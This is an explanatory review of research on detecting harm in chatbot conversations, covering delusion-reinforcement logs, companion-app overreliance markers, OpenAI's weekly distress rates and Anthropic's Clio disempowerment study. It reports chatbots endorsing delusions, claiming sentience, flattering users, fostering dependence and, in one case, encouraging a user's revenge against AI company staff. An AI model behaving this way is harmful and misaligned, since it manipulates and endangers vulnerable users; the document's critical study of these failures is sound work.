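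The study also has no comparison group, which matters most for sycophancy. Praise or encouragement was the most common code, found in 65% of chatbot messages, but chatbots also often praise unharmed users, such as someone asking for help with a cover letter. Without logs from such users, nobody can tell whether 65% is high. Moore and colleagues say that their inventory describes what happened to these 19 people and should not be used to distinguish delusional logs from others. Half of the conversations in the logs had 14 messages or fewer, so many may have been unremarkable.

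### Romantic talk and claims of sentience

Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 expressed friendship and treated it as a person. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. The researchers compared how often each code appeared in the three messages after a given code with how often it appeared in the logs as a whole, to see which kinds of messages tended to follow others.

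After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures seem to be odds ratios, which overstate the change in probability when an event is already common. If a chatbot had a 25% chance of expressing romantic interest in any three messages, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise that chance to about 71%, a little under three times the original.

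The 7.4 figure is also hard to interpret because it compares replies to romantic messages with the rate across all the logs, including those of people who talked mainly about physics. Romantic messages usually come from romantic conversations, so some of the difference would be there even if the user's words had no effect on the reply. To isolate the effect of the message, a researcher would have to compare replies within the same conversation or, better, give a chatbot the same history with and without the romantic message.

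Part of the link between romance and sentience also comes from how the two are defined. The code for sentience covers any emotion the chatbot attributes to itself, and "I love you" is one of its examples. A chatbot that says "I love you" back to a user can therefore meet both definitions at once.

Romance also went with longer conversations. After either side sent a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer. Romance may keep people talking, but this comparison can't establish that, because the same relative position leaves more messages to come in a longer conversation. The halfway point of a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, compared with ten in a 20-message conversation. The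 result would therefore look the same if romance simply tended to occur in long conversations, whether because it lengthened them, because people need time to become intimate, or because lonely people both talk longer and fall in love more readily. The calculation also didn't adjust for who was talking, so one person who often had long romantic chats could contribute much of the effect.

Romantic talk paired with claims of sentience still has some value as a joint marker. The two chatbot-side codes were among those the model identified most accurately. Each is ambiguous alone, since romantic talk can be part of an agreed game, and a chatbot may discuss its own consciousness because a philosophy student asked. When a general assistant both professes love and says it is conscious, it gives the user a reason to take the love seriously.

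On a companion app, the pair would be much less informative, because a character designed to play a boyfriend will say "I love you" to nearly everyone. A narrower version might work better, in which the chatbot claims awareness as well as affection and the user acts on the claim outside the story, by planning a wedding or trying to protect the chatbot from deletion. Concern that a "conscious" chatbot would be erased recurred in the logs. Nobody has yet tested whether this narrower version distinguishes harmed users from contented ones.

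The pair would also miss many people. In the messages after a declaration of romantic interest, users expressed delusions 0.4 times as often as usual. Moore and colleagues noticed one group who formed a romance with the chatbot and another who treated it as a friend and collaborator in discovering fantastical technologies. People in the second group might never express romantic interest.

### Did the chatbot lead or follow?

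A chatbot that endorses a delusion might be making it worse, or it might be echoing a belief the user would have held anyway. Mehta and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by testing whether a chatbot's delusional messages helped predict later delusional messages from the user, after controlling for the user's own earlier messages.

In their statistical model, each delusional message adds 1 to a running total, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn. If u is 1 when the previous message was delusional and 0 when it wasn't, the total z after each turn is

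z(new) = e^(−λ) × (z(old) + u)

where λ sets how quickly the influence fades. With a half-life of two turns, for example, a message has half its original influence after two turns and a quarter after four. When delusional messages arrive faster than the old ones fade, the total climbs. The model keeps four such totals: the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's on the chatbot, and each side's on itself. Each total is then multiplied by a strength, β, and added to the log-odds that the next message will be delusional.

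The statistical model fitted the logs substantially better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The chatbot's largest influence was on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and raised the odds for the user's next message by a factor of about 1.5. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel. A language model continues the text so far, and once that text includes its own agreement that the user can see the future, agreeing again is the consistent way to continue.

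This evidence is predictive and doesn't prove cause. If a conversation moves to telepathy, both sides may keep producing delusional messages because of the topic, with neither influencing the other. The model also treated every label as correct, although only about two-thirds of the flagged user delusions matched the human majority's judgment. It included no data on what happened when a chatbot corrected the user. The researchers point out that contradicting a psychotic patient is known to be a poor remedy, so a chatbot that simply disagreed might not have helped.

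The finding suggests, though, that an observer can learn more from the next few messages than from a single bad reply. Chatbots will sometimes endorse nonsense, and the later messages show whether they recover or keep building on it. Mehta and colleagues want developers to test for this recovery. They don't think their own labelling system is fit for diagnosis, screening the public or automatic action against accounts.

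Starting a new conversation may not solve the problem for users who try to bring the same chatbot back. Six of the 19 participants had developed rituals, and some used them to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One asked the chatbot for a passage that would restore its personality, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. Another opened with a set greeting to verify that the same being had answered. A new conversation removes the old text unless a memory feature brings it back, and the statistical model resets every total to zero. That reset is a doubtful assumption for these people. Their habits are also a promising user-side marker, since software can find a repeated passage without interpreting it. Roleplayers save and reuse character descriptions too, so the marker would depend on whether the user believed they were bringing somebody back.

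### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because mistakes here would be serious, two researchers read every user message that the language model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal or about self-harm, and 82 of 133 as violent. The model was therefore wrong about more than a third of the messages it had flagged for violence toward others.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm messages | After violent messages |
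|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act (for self-harm, including referrals to outside help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because a chatbot could do more than one of these things. Acknowledging the feelings is often good practice, since talking about suicidal thoughts can help a patient. The other two rows show failures, which were much worse for violence. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot proposed that he first try to resurrect her, and told him that if he still wanted revenge afterwards, he should take it with her beside him. A reader looking for calls to immediate violence might miss this reply because it recommends waiting, but it accepts the delusion that gave him his motive.

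The exact percentages are less reliable than the case. The researchers verified the users' messages by hand but relied on the language model to classify the chatbot's replies. In the accuracy check, human raters confirmed only three of the model's ten flags for encouraging violence and three of ten for discouraging it, so both figures may be too high. Also, only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The one-third figure therefore mostly describes how chatbots answered a couple of users, and it would be a mistake to apply it to violent messages in general.

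Several participants went through repeated crises while using the chatbot. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that a helpline number may not be enough for some people. They suggest exploring whether trained crisis responders could instead review flagged chats and join the conversation.

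## Conversations donated by ordinary companion-app users

Conversations from ordinary users can show, at least partly, which behaviors also occur in harmless relationships, which logs from 19 people who all reported harm cannot. Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations that 110 adults had with characters on Character.AI or Replika. They looked for signs of overreliance and, separately, for evidence that the relationship had hurt the user.

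The conversations came from an earlier study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 American users of the two apps. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person received $5 for the survey and could earn another $15 by sharing their chat history, which 167 did. Nguyen and colleagues left out 37 people who had sent only screenshots, then removed the 41 transcripts that were purely roleplay.

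### The 14 behaviors

The researchers' Taxonomy of Relational Risks consists of two lists. The first contains 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance, drawn from 44 published studies. The second contains 35 kinds of relational harm, such as distress, loss of autonomy and isolation, drawn from 69 papers on relationships with people and with chatbots. Because the lists are separate, the researchers can check whether the behaviors occur alongside harm instead of assuming that they do.

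A bad outcome counted as harm only if the transcript linked it to the chatbot. Three to five people labelled each transcript independently and then reviewed the combined labels. The researchers kept the labels that a majority supported.

| Behavior | What the user does | Invented example | Labels | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a real companion | Relates to it as a friend or partner, worries about it, or credits it with feelings | "How was your day? I was worried about you." | 457 | 58 |
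| Shares private life | Tells it personally meaningful things about family, health, money or trauma | "Dad's drinking again and I can't sleep." | 608 | 35 |
| Trusts its judgment | Asks for, accepts or acts on its personal advice | "Should I take him back? You're usually right." | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on it emotionally | Relies on it for comfort, relief or closeness | "I need you to calm me down again." | 178 | 16 |
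| Defers to it emotionally | Gives it authority over what their feelings mean or what to do about a serious personal matter | "Am I overreacting? I'll go with whatever you say." | 87 | 13 |
| Catches its mood | Changes mood visibly in response to its words or simulated feelings | "Great, now you've got me crying." | 32 | 9 |
| Is upset when it breaks role | Becomes distressed or hostile when it departs from its expected character | "Why do you suddenly sound like a help desk?" | 42 | 8 |
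| Is hurt by conflict with it | Treats something it said as a personal injury | "That was cruel. I thought you cared." | 24 | 6 |
| Claims it is irreplaceable | Says it understands or supports them as no person does | "You're the only one who gets me." | 16 | 5 |
| Feels no need for other people | Says the chatbot has reduced their wish for human company | "I don't bother ringing my friends now." | 5 | 5 |
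| Feels less alone | Says it fills a gap in their human company | "The flat isn't so empty with you here." | 7 | 4 |
| Makes it part of their identity | Describes it as part of who they are or of their life story | "I wouldn't be me without you." | 26 | 3 |
| Fears losing it | Expresses fear, grief or panic about separation from it or changes to it | "Please don't let the update change you." | 27 | 2 |
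| Cannot stop returning | Reports failing to cut down, or returning despite bad consequences | "I've deleted this app twice this week." | 1 | 1 |

(One message can carry several labels.)

### How often the behaviors went with harm

At least one of the behaviors appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The median conversation among those 72 had four labelled messages. Five conversations held 60.7% of all the labelled messages, and the top two had 294 and 240. The label counts in the table therefore mostly reflect a few intense relationships, so the number of conversations is a better measure of how widespread a behavior is.

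Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), each from a different person. Even if all 12 were among the 72 conversations with overreliance behaviors, the other 60 would have shown no observable harm. Treating any of the 14 behaviors as a warning sign would therefore flag nearly two-thirds of all conversations and be right at most one time in six. That is a small improvement on picking conversations at random, which would be right about one time in ten.

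The 60 conversations may not all have been harmless, since a transcript only contains what the user chose to type. Thirteen of the 35 kinds of harm never appeared, including isolation and depression. Someone who has stopped seeing friends has no particular reason to mention it to a chatbot. But some of the harm that the readers did find was fairly minor. One of the 12 cases was a brief chat in which mismatched jokes caused tension and the user turned down the chatbot's offer of friendship. Negative emotions were the most common harm, with 37 of the 117 labels, followed by dependency with 19 and anger with 14.

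Twelve cases are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Of the people Hwang and colleagues surveyed, 136 did not share their chats. Those with the most painful or embarrassing chats may have been the least willing to share them, which would make harm look rarer than it is. People absorbed in a relationship may have been more willing to share theirs, which would make the behaviors look more common than they are. The sample included nobody under 18.

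### Which behaviors are more telling

The two most common behaviors are probably the weakest signs of harm, because neither shows whether the user can stop or still sees other people. Users treated the AI as a real companion in 58 of the 72 conversations, which is what these apps are for. One user asked a character about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its experiences. Users shared their private lives in fewer conversations, but about 17 times in each, because a story about a family argument takes several messages to tell.

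The rarer behaviors come closer to what overreliance means. A user who feels no need for other people is reporting a change in their life outside the chatbot. A user who calls the chatbot irreplaceable is rating it above people, though for someone who was already isolated, that may be accurate. Fear of losing the chatbot appeared 27 times across only two conversations, so it was a recurring worry for those users. One of them told the chatbot that the chatbot no longer seemed to care whether she came around.

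These are reasons to expect the rare behaviors to be more informative, but nobody has tested this. Nguyen and colleagues examined which harms occurred together with only the five most common behaviors. The comparison is still useful once it accounts for how common each behavior is.

| Behavior | Pairings with a harm | Pairings per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to it emotionally | 20 | 23 |
| Depends on it emotionally | 25 | 14 |
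| Trusts its judgment | 21 | 10 |
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 27 | 6 |
| Shares private life | 26 | 4 |

Relative to how often it occurs, treating the AI as a companion ranks near the bottom for danger, well below emotional deference, although it looks the most dangerous by raw count.

Some of this comes from the definitions, because dependency is one of the 35 harms, and a user who depends on the chatbot emotionally can easily receive a label from each list for much the same conduct. That accounts for 11 of the 25 pairings for emotional dependence. Without any of the dependency pairings, deference still comes first, at 16 per 100 labels, and emotional dependence falls to 8. All the pairings come from 12 people, so the ranking could change with a few more cases. It does make sense that deference ranks first, though, because someone who lets a chatbot decide whether their anger at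 a partner is justified is trusting a judgment based on only one side of the story.

### How the behaviors combine

One of the 12 users confided in a character called Gackt about her boyfriend, her sexuality and her personality. She relied on its advice about whether to stay with him and told it that if they broke up and things went badly, "I'll hold you responsible." (Nguyen and colleagues paraphrased all their quotations to protect the donors.) She was sad to be venting to an AI, because "it feels like I have no one else". She once suggested that she and Gackt date instead.

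Each of these messages is ambiguous on its own. Plenty of people discuss a boyfriend with a chatbot, and the line about responsibility could be a joke. Together they show a woman who was giving the chatbot a say over one of her closest relationships and felt she had nobody else to ask. She still used some of her own judgment. When Gackt kept attributing her troubles to her emotional patterns, she objected that she was not naive and did not need rescuing. We also can't tell from the transcript whether she was lonely long before she met Gackt.

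A second user treated a character called Alaric as her romantic partner. She complained that it had stopped sending her gifts, flowers and poems, and she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it. She also told it that it had saved her and helped keep her alive, and it had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Her conversation shows affection, dependence and fear of losing the chatbot. An abrupt intervention, such as cutting off her access, might have caused the loss she feared.

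Some younger users also report this kind of guilt. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. Another described a character that responded as though upset whenever the user planned to be away. Such replies are a model-side marker, and the 14 behaviors cover only what the user writes.

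Based on the 12 cases, Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should act on recurring combinations of behaviors rather than single signals. Affection or disclosure alone is common and often harmless, but it becomes more worrying when it keeps occurring alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. They also oppose combining the behaviors into one overreliance score, because a user who defers to the chatbot needs different help from one who is dropping friends. They want companies to have stronger evidence before responding more severely, since a false alarm may disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive.

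The argument is sensible, but the study does not test it. The researchers closely examined the 12 conversations with harm and found combinations in them. They did not report doing the same for conversations with overreliance behaviors but no harm, where combinations might be nearly as common. Length could also produce the pattern, because a conversation of 2,000 messages is more likely than one of 20 to contain several behaviors and to contain something hurtful. A fair test would compare harmful and harmless conversations of similar length, and check whether the combination came before the harm.

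### What software detected

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the behaviors without human readers. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, which anyone can download, so they could keep the donated chats on their own machines instead of sending them to an AI company. The models answered yes-or-no questions, each about one behavior in one message, with up to five messages on either side for context.

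They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into a single number:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1, which combines precision and recall, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.67 for one with 60% precision and 75% recall. The researchers considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 for the behavior was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviors had at least one satisfactory detector.

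| Behavior | Precision | Recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it is irreplaceable | 100% | 92% | 0.957 |
| Fears losing it | 95% | 95% | 0.955 |
| Defers to it emotionally | 100% | 87% | 0.931 |
| Trusts its judgment | 89% | 94% | 0.912 |
| Shares private life | 79% | 91% | 0.848 |
| Depends on it emotionally | 79% | 78% | 0.784 |
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 63% | 79% | 0.700 |
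| Feels no need for other people | – | 0% | 0 |
| Cannot stop returning | – | 0% | 0 |

The models were good at detecting claims that the chatbot is irreplaceable, probably because people make them in fairly direct language. Of the behaviors they could detect at all, they were worst at detecting when users treated the AI as a real companion, which can look like ordinary politeness or affection. That behavior is also one of the least informative, so missing it matters less.

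The scores overstate how well the models would detect these behaviors in live use. The researchers tried 24 set-ups for each behavior, varying the model, the instructions and whether it reasoned before answering, and the table reports the best result, measured on the same messages used to choose it. The models were also given messages that came after the one in question, which a live alarm would not yet have. The rarest behaviors had very few test examples. One set-up scored a perfect 1.0 for users who feel less alone, but that behavior had only seven labels in four conversations, and most of the other set-ups missed it completely. Precision would also be lower in real use, where the behaviors are rarer than in the test data.

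### What the text leaves out

No set-up ever detected two behaviors that are central to the idea of overreliance: feeling no need for other people and being unable to stop returning. This is partly because the first had only five labels and the second had one, so the result shows very little about how well the models would do with more examples. In some set-ups, the researchers gave the models sample messages, always taken from other users. Only one case of compulsive return was known, so there was no other user to take a positive sample from.

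One reason these signs are scarce is that compulsion happens mostly between conversations. A person may decide to stop, open the app again two days later, and begin the new conversation with "hey". Only the dates would show the return, and they would not show that the user had tried to stop. Dates were often missing from the donated conversations, and where they survived, half of the donors had two sessions or fewer. Withdrawal from friends is similarly hard to detect, because the main evidence is what the user didn't do, such as call a friend.

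Evidence from ChatGPT users also suggests that a person's wording is a poor guide to how they are doing. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 766 people who had answered a standard questionnaire about depression. About a quarter of them had at least moderate symptoms. The best model based on language alone identified 49% of the people with such symptoms, and only 34% of the people it flagged had them. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, it would rank the first as more likely to have them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

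The two teams set their software different tasks, one detecting overreliance and the other depression. Software can identify a message saying that only the chatbot understands the user from the text alone, but even thousands of messages may not contain enough information to show whether the writer is depressed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest adding usage patterns and users' own reports. The survey by Hwang and colleagues had already asked for some of this information, including whether users felt a growing urge to use their companion and would become restless without it. Linking those answers to the same people's transcripts could show whether the 14 behaviors match what users say about themselves.

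### Telling roleplay from sincere speech

Nguyen and colleagues removed the 41 roleplay transcripts because a character's despair is not necessarily the user's. In these transcripts, people narrated events in the third person, took on fictional identities or spoke for several characters to move a plot along. Labelling such a story as overreliance would treat a character's words as evidence about the user.

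The researchers excluded only transcripts that were roleplay throughout, so a good deal of make-believe remained. Among the 12 harmful cases, one was about a fictional breakup with an "ex" and another about an imagined flirtation. The woman who talked to Alaric had an imagined family with the chatbot. If the distress in two of the 12 conversations was only acting, the rate of harm drops from 10.5% to 8.8%. The count could also be too low. If harm was as common in the 41 excluded transcripts as in the rest, the researchers missed about four cases.

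Another team, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), filtered the same donations differently in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. They removed conversations in which the user was narrating a story or playing a character disconnected from their real identity, along with those that contained little beyond greetings. They kept 145 of 553 transcripts, from 92 people. They evidently counted transcripts differently than the first team did, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Even after this filtering, when they grouped the remaining Replika conversations by content, one of the two groups mixed roleplay with long passages of venting.

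Users can also express real distress through fiction. One of the Reddit users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it to someone directly. Both teams' rules could have excluded that conversation. Another user felt that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved, and a third sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in life or in a chat. Researchers could not check any of these accounts or the writers' ages, but the accounts suggest that roleplay can lead to harm as well as cause false alarms.

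Conversations are often only partly roleplay, so it may be more useful to check each message for a connection between the story and the user's own life than to ask whether the whole conversation is roleplay. For example, a user might mention that they cancelled real plans to continue the story, or that the character's panic attack was like the one they had on Tuesday. Researchers would need to keep the fictional passages and label them separately. This means more reading, and careful readers will still disagree about some messages.

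## Company measurements across millions of conversations

Nearly half of the companion-app users Hwang and colleagues surveyed kept their chats private, so donated conversations cannot show how common a marker is among all users. Companies hold everyone's conversations and can use software to label them, but they find only what they look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while some users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, not signs of self-harm or distress.

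### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI has since started looking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives estimates for three kinds of trouble.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
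| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts 0.15% at about 1.2 million users a week and 0.07% at about 560,000. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI tries to separate healthy engagement from concerning attachment. Its working definition calls attachment concerning when a user seems devoted to the chatbot alone and their human relationships, well-being or responsibilities suffer as a result. This is close to what Nguyen and colleagues call overreliance, because it depends on harm to the user rather than how fond they sound. Most of that harm occurs outside the chat, though, so software has to rely on what the user mentions. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, but someone with plenty of friends might also say that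 after a bad week. The published rate is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which is looser than the definition, so it does not measure the share of users whom ChatGPT is harming.

The two columns give a rough idea of how often the signs appear in an affected user's messages. If users with heightened attachment send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows it (0.03 ÷ 0.15). They probably send more than average, which would make the share lower.

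A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people show a sign over a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users show the sign every week, to 7.8%, if different users show it each week. Attachment probably lasts longer than a suicidal crisis, so the two identical weekly rates may represent different numbers of people over a year.

OpenAI acknowledges a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms, and explains that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". The post gives no figure for either precision or recall, and both affect the estimate. If 0.15% is simply the share of users that the software flagged, the true rate is

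true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

The true rate would be 0.10% with 50% precision and 75% recall, or 0.45% with 90% precision and 30% recall. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

The post gives one reliability figure, 71–77% agreement among clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's responses, and the figure is how often they agreed on whether a response was desirable. If they approved of about half the responses, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. So experts differ a good deal about how a chatbot should reply to someone in trouble. The figure doesn't measure how well software identifies such a person.

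Two later OpenAI posts focus more on safeguards than on prevalence, and neither gives a new rate of heightened attachment. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million of them would show heightened attachment each week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short-lived notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. The notes could help with cases like Adam Raine's, where the meaning of a late message depended on earlier ones. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not attachment.

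System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, contain many more numbers. Most come from deliberately difficult tests of the chatbot's replies, so they cannot show how many users are in trouble. A model could improve on these tests while the number of users attached to it grew. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI says the test conversations are closer to a "worst case" and usually include bad replies from older models. In the GPT-5.6 card, it warns again that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

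### Emotional cues among heavy voice users

Rates for the whole user base do not show whether emotional conversations are spread across many users or come from a few. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, using more than 3 million conversations. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which prompts a language model with one question about a conversation.

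Five broad classifiers test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and remarks about self-worth. If any of them is positive, the software applies the related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones. If none is positive, it skips the narrower questions and records "no" for all of them. This saves a great deal of computing, but any cue that the first stage misses is lost. Of the 20 narrower questions, twelve concern the user's messages, such as whether the user expresses affection. Six concern the chatbot's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or "sweetie", and two concern an exchange between them.

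The researchers checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgments about individual conversations. They also analysed only English conversations. "Problematic use" deserves particular caution because the classifier has to infer compulsion from a transcript, something Nguyen and colleagues' software never did successfully.

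Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. For the main study, they identified the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day, repeated this on a rolling basis, and followed everyone who entered the group. They compared these "power users" with randomly chosen users of the same voice mode. The power users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

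Emotional cues were unusual even among power users. The researchers looked at about 6,000 power users whose conversations were mostly in English. For most cues, the majority of these users showed the cue rarely or never, for instance in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. This is good evidence that heavy use alone is a poor marker, because most of the heaviest users showed very few cues even in voice conversations, where cues were more common than in text.

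Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each classifier, so the result does not establish that one small group shows all the cues. The 10% of users who most often sought support may not be the same 10% whom ChatGPT most often called "honey". A high rate of cues also does not by itself show harm, since seeking support is one of the cues.

The researchers also surveyed users and linked the 4,076 responses to their accounts. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Among the about 400 respondents with enough English conversations to analyse, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection, sought more support and more often attributed human qualities to it. The classifiers therefore seem to detect something that users themselves recognise. But the survey probably missed many people who used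 ChatGPT mainly by talking to it, because it appeared only on the website and Advanced Voice Mode had launched only on phones at the time.

To look for change, Phang and colleagues took users with at least 14 days of activity and fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing each cue. Most of the lines were flat or falling, and a small number rose. The rising group is the one a warning system would want to find, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had caused the increase or something had happened in the user's life. (They ran a 28-day randomised trial alongside this study to examine cause.)

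### How Clio groups conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic has studied conversations with its chatbot, Claude, using Clio, a tool that lets researchers find patterns in conversations without reading them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers are from Anthropic, and two have ties to the University of Toronto.

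A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discards irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user has malicious intentions. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" in several categories, then writes a short description of the relevant behavior. For the invented exchange about the cancelled visit, it might write that the user calls the AI her only source of understanding, and that the AI criticises a relative it knows about only from her.

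Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. A method called k-means then sorts the lists into groups. It starts with a set number of central points, assigns each description to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model then writes a summary of each group, which the researchers read.

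This protects users' privacy, but it puts several layers of software between the researchers and the conversation. The summaries illustrate what users said with phrases that are not exact quotations. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries were not entirely faithful to the transcripts.

### Three distortions and four amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In the invented exchange, the chatbot could distort the user's view of reality by convincing her that her sister has never cared about her. It could distort her value judgment by declaring that cutting off a difficult sister is right. It could distort her actions by writing the message that ends the relationship,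 if she sent it against her own values.

Because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did next, the researchers rated the potential for each distortion, not whether it had happened. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortions more likely. The approximate rates below come from the summary Anthropic published with the paper.

| Category | What "severe" means | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
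|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
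| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats the chatbot as a ruler or a god | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

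A pleasant routine counts as mild attachment. "You understand me better than anyone" is moderate, and "I don't know who I am without you" is severe. The remark in the invented exchange that only the chatbot "gets" her would probably rate as moderate.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total.

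The researchers found that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The first screening stage also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so the rates may be somewhat low.

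### Telltale phrases

In the conversations with potential for action distortion, users asked "what should I say" and "what do I respond", accepted the chatbot's text with "perfect", and came back for help with the next message. Some romantic conversations continued like this for more than 50 exchanges. Repeated requests are a more useful marker than a single request, since most people who ask for help with one awkward message want only that.

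In reality distortion, the chatbot usually confirmed what the user already believed, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users who thought they were under surveillance asked "am I crazy?" and treated each reassurance as proof. The plaintiff's account in Doe v. OpenAI and the case report by Pierre and colleagues both include a similar reassurance about sanity, but those conversations were with another company's chatbot. In most groups, the potential for reality distortion increased as the conversation went on. The other two distortions mostly stayed at the same level, so a detector that relied on escalation would tend to miss them.

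A keyword search for "Master" would not reliably identify users who submit to Claude's authority. Some users called Claude "Master", described themselves as its servant and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But the 539 conversations in this analysis of authority projection also included users who made Claude call *them* "Master", and others who were roleplaying. Roleplay might help explain why severe authority projection was more common than moderate, a pattern found in no other category.

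Users who expressed attachment were less often pretending. In one large group of severe cases, more than half said their romantic relationship with the AI was real. Some had written "memory files" to preserve the AI's identity from one conversation to the next, much like the rituals Moore and colleagues found.

All four amplifying factors were associated with more potential for distortion, and the association was generally stronger when the factor was more severe. The method may explain some of this, because the same model rated both the factors and the potential for distortion from the same transcript. For example, the sentence "you know better than me, tell me what to do" is evidence of both authority projection and action distortion.

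Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to return and tell the chatbot. They are probably right, but at rates this low, a few mislabeled conversations could also have inflated the figures.

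### Why approval is not a sign of safety

Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

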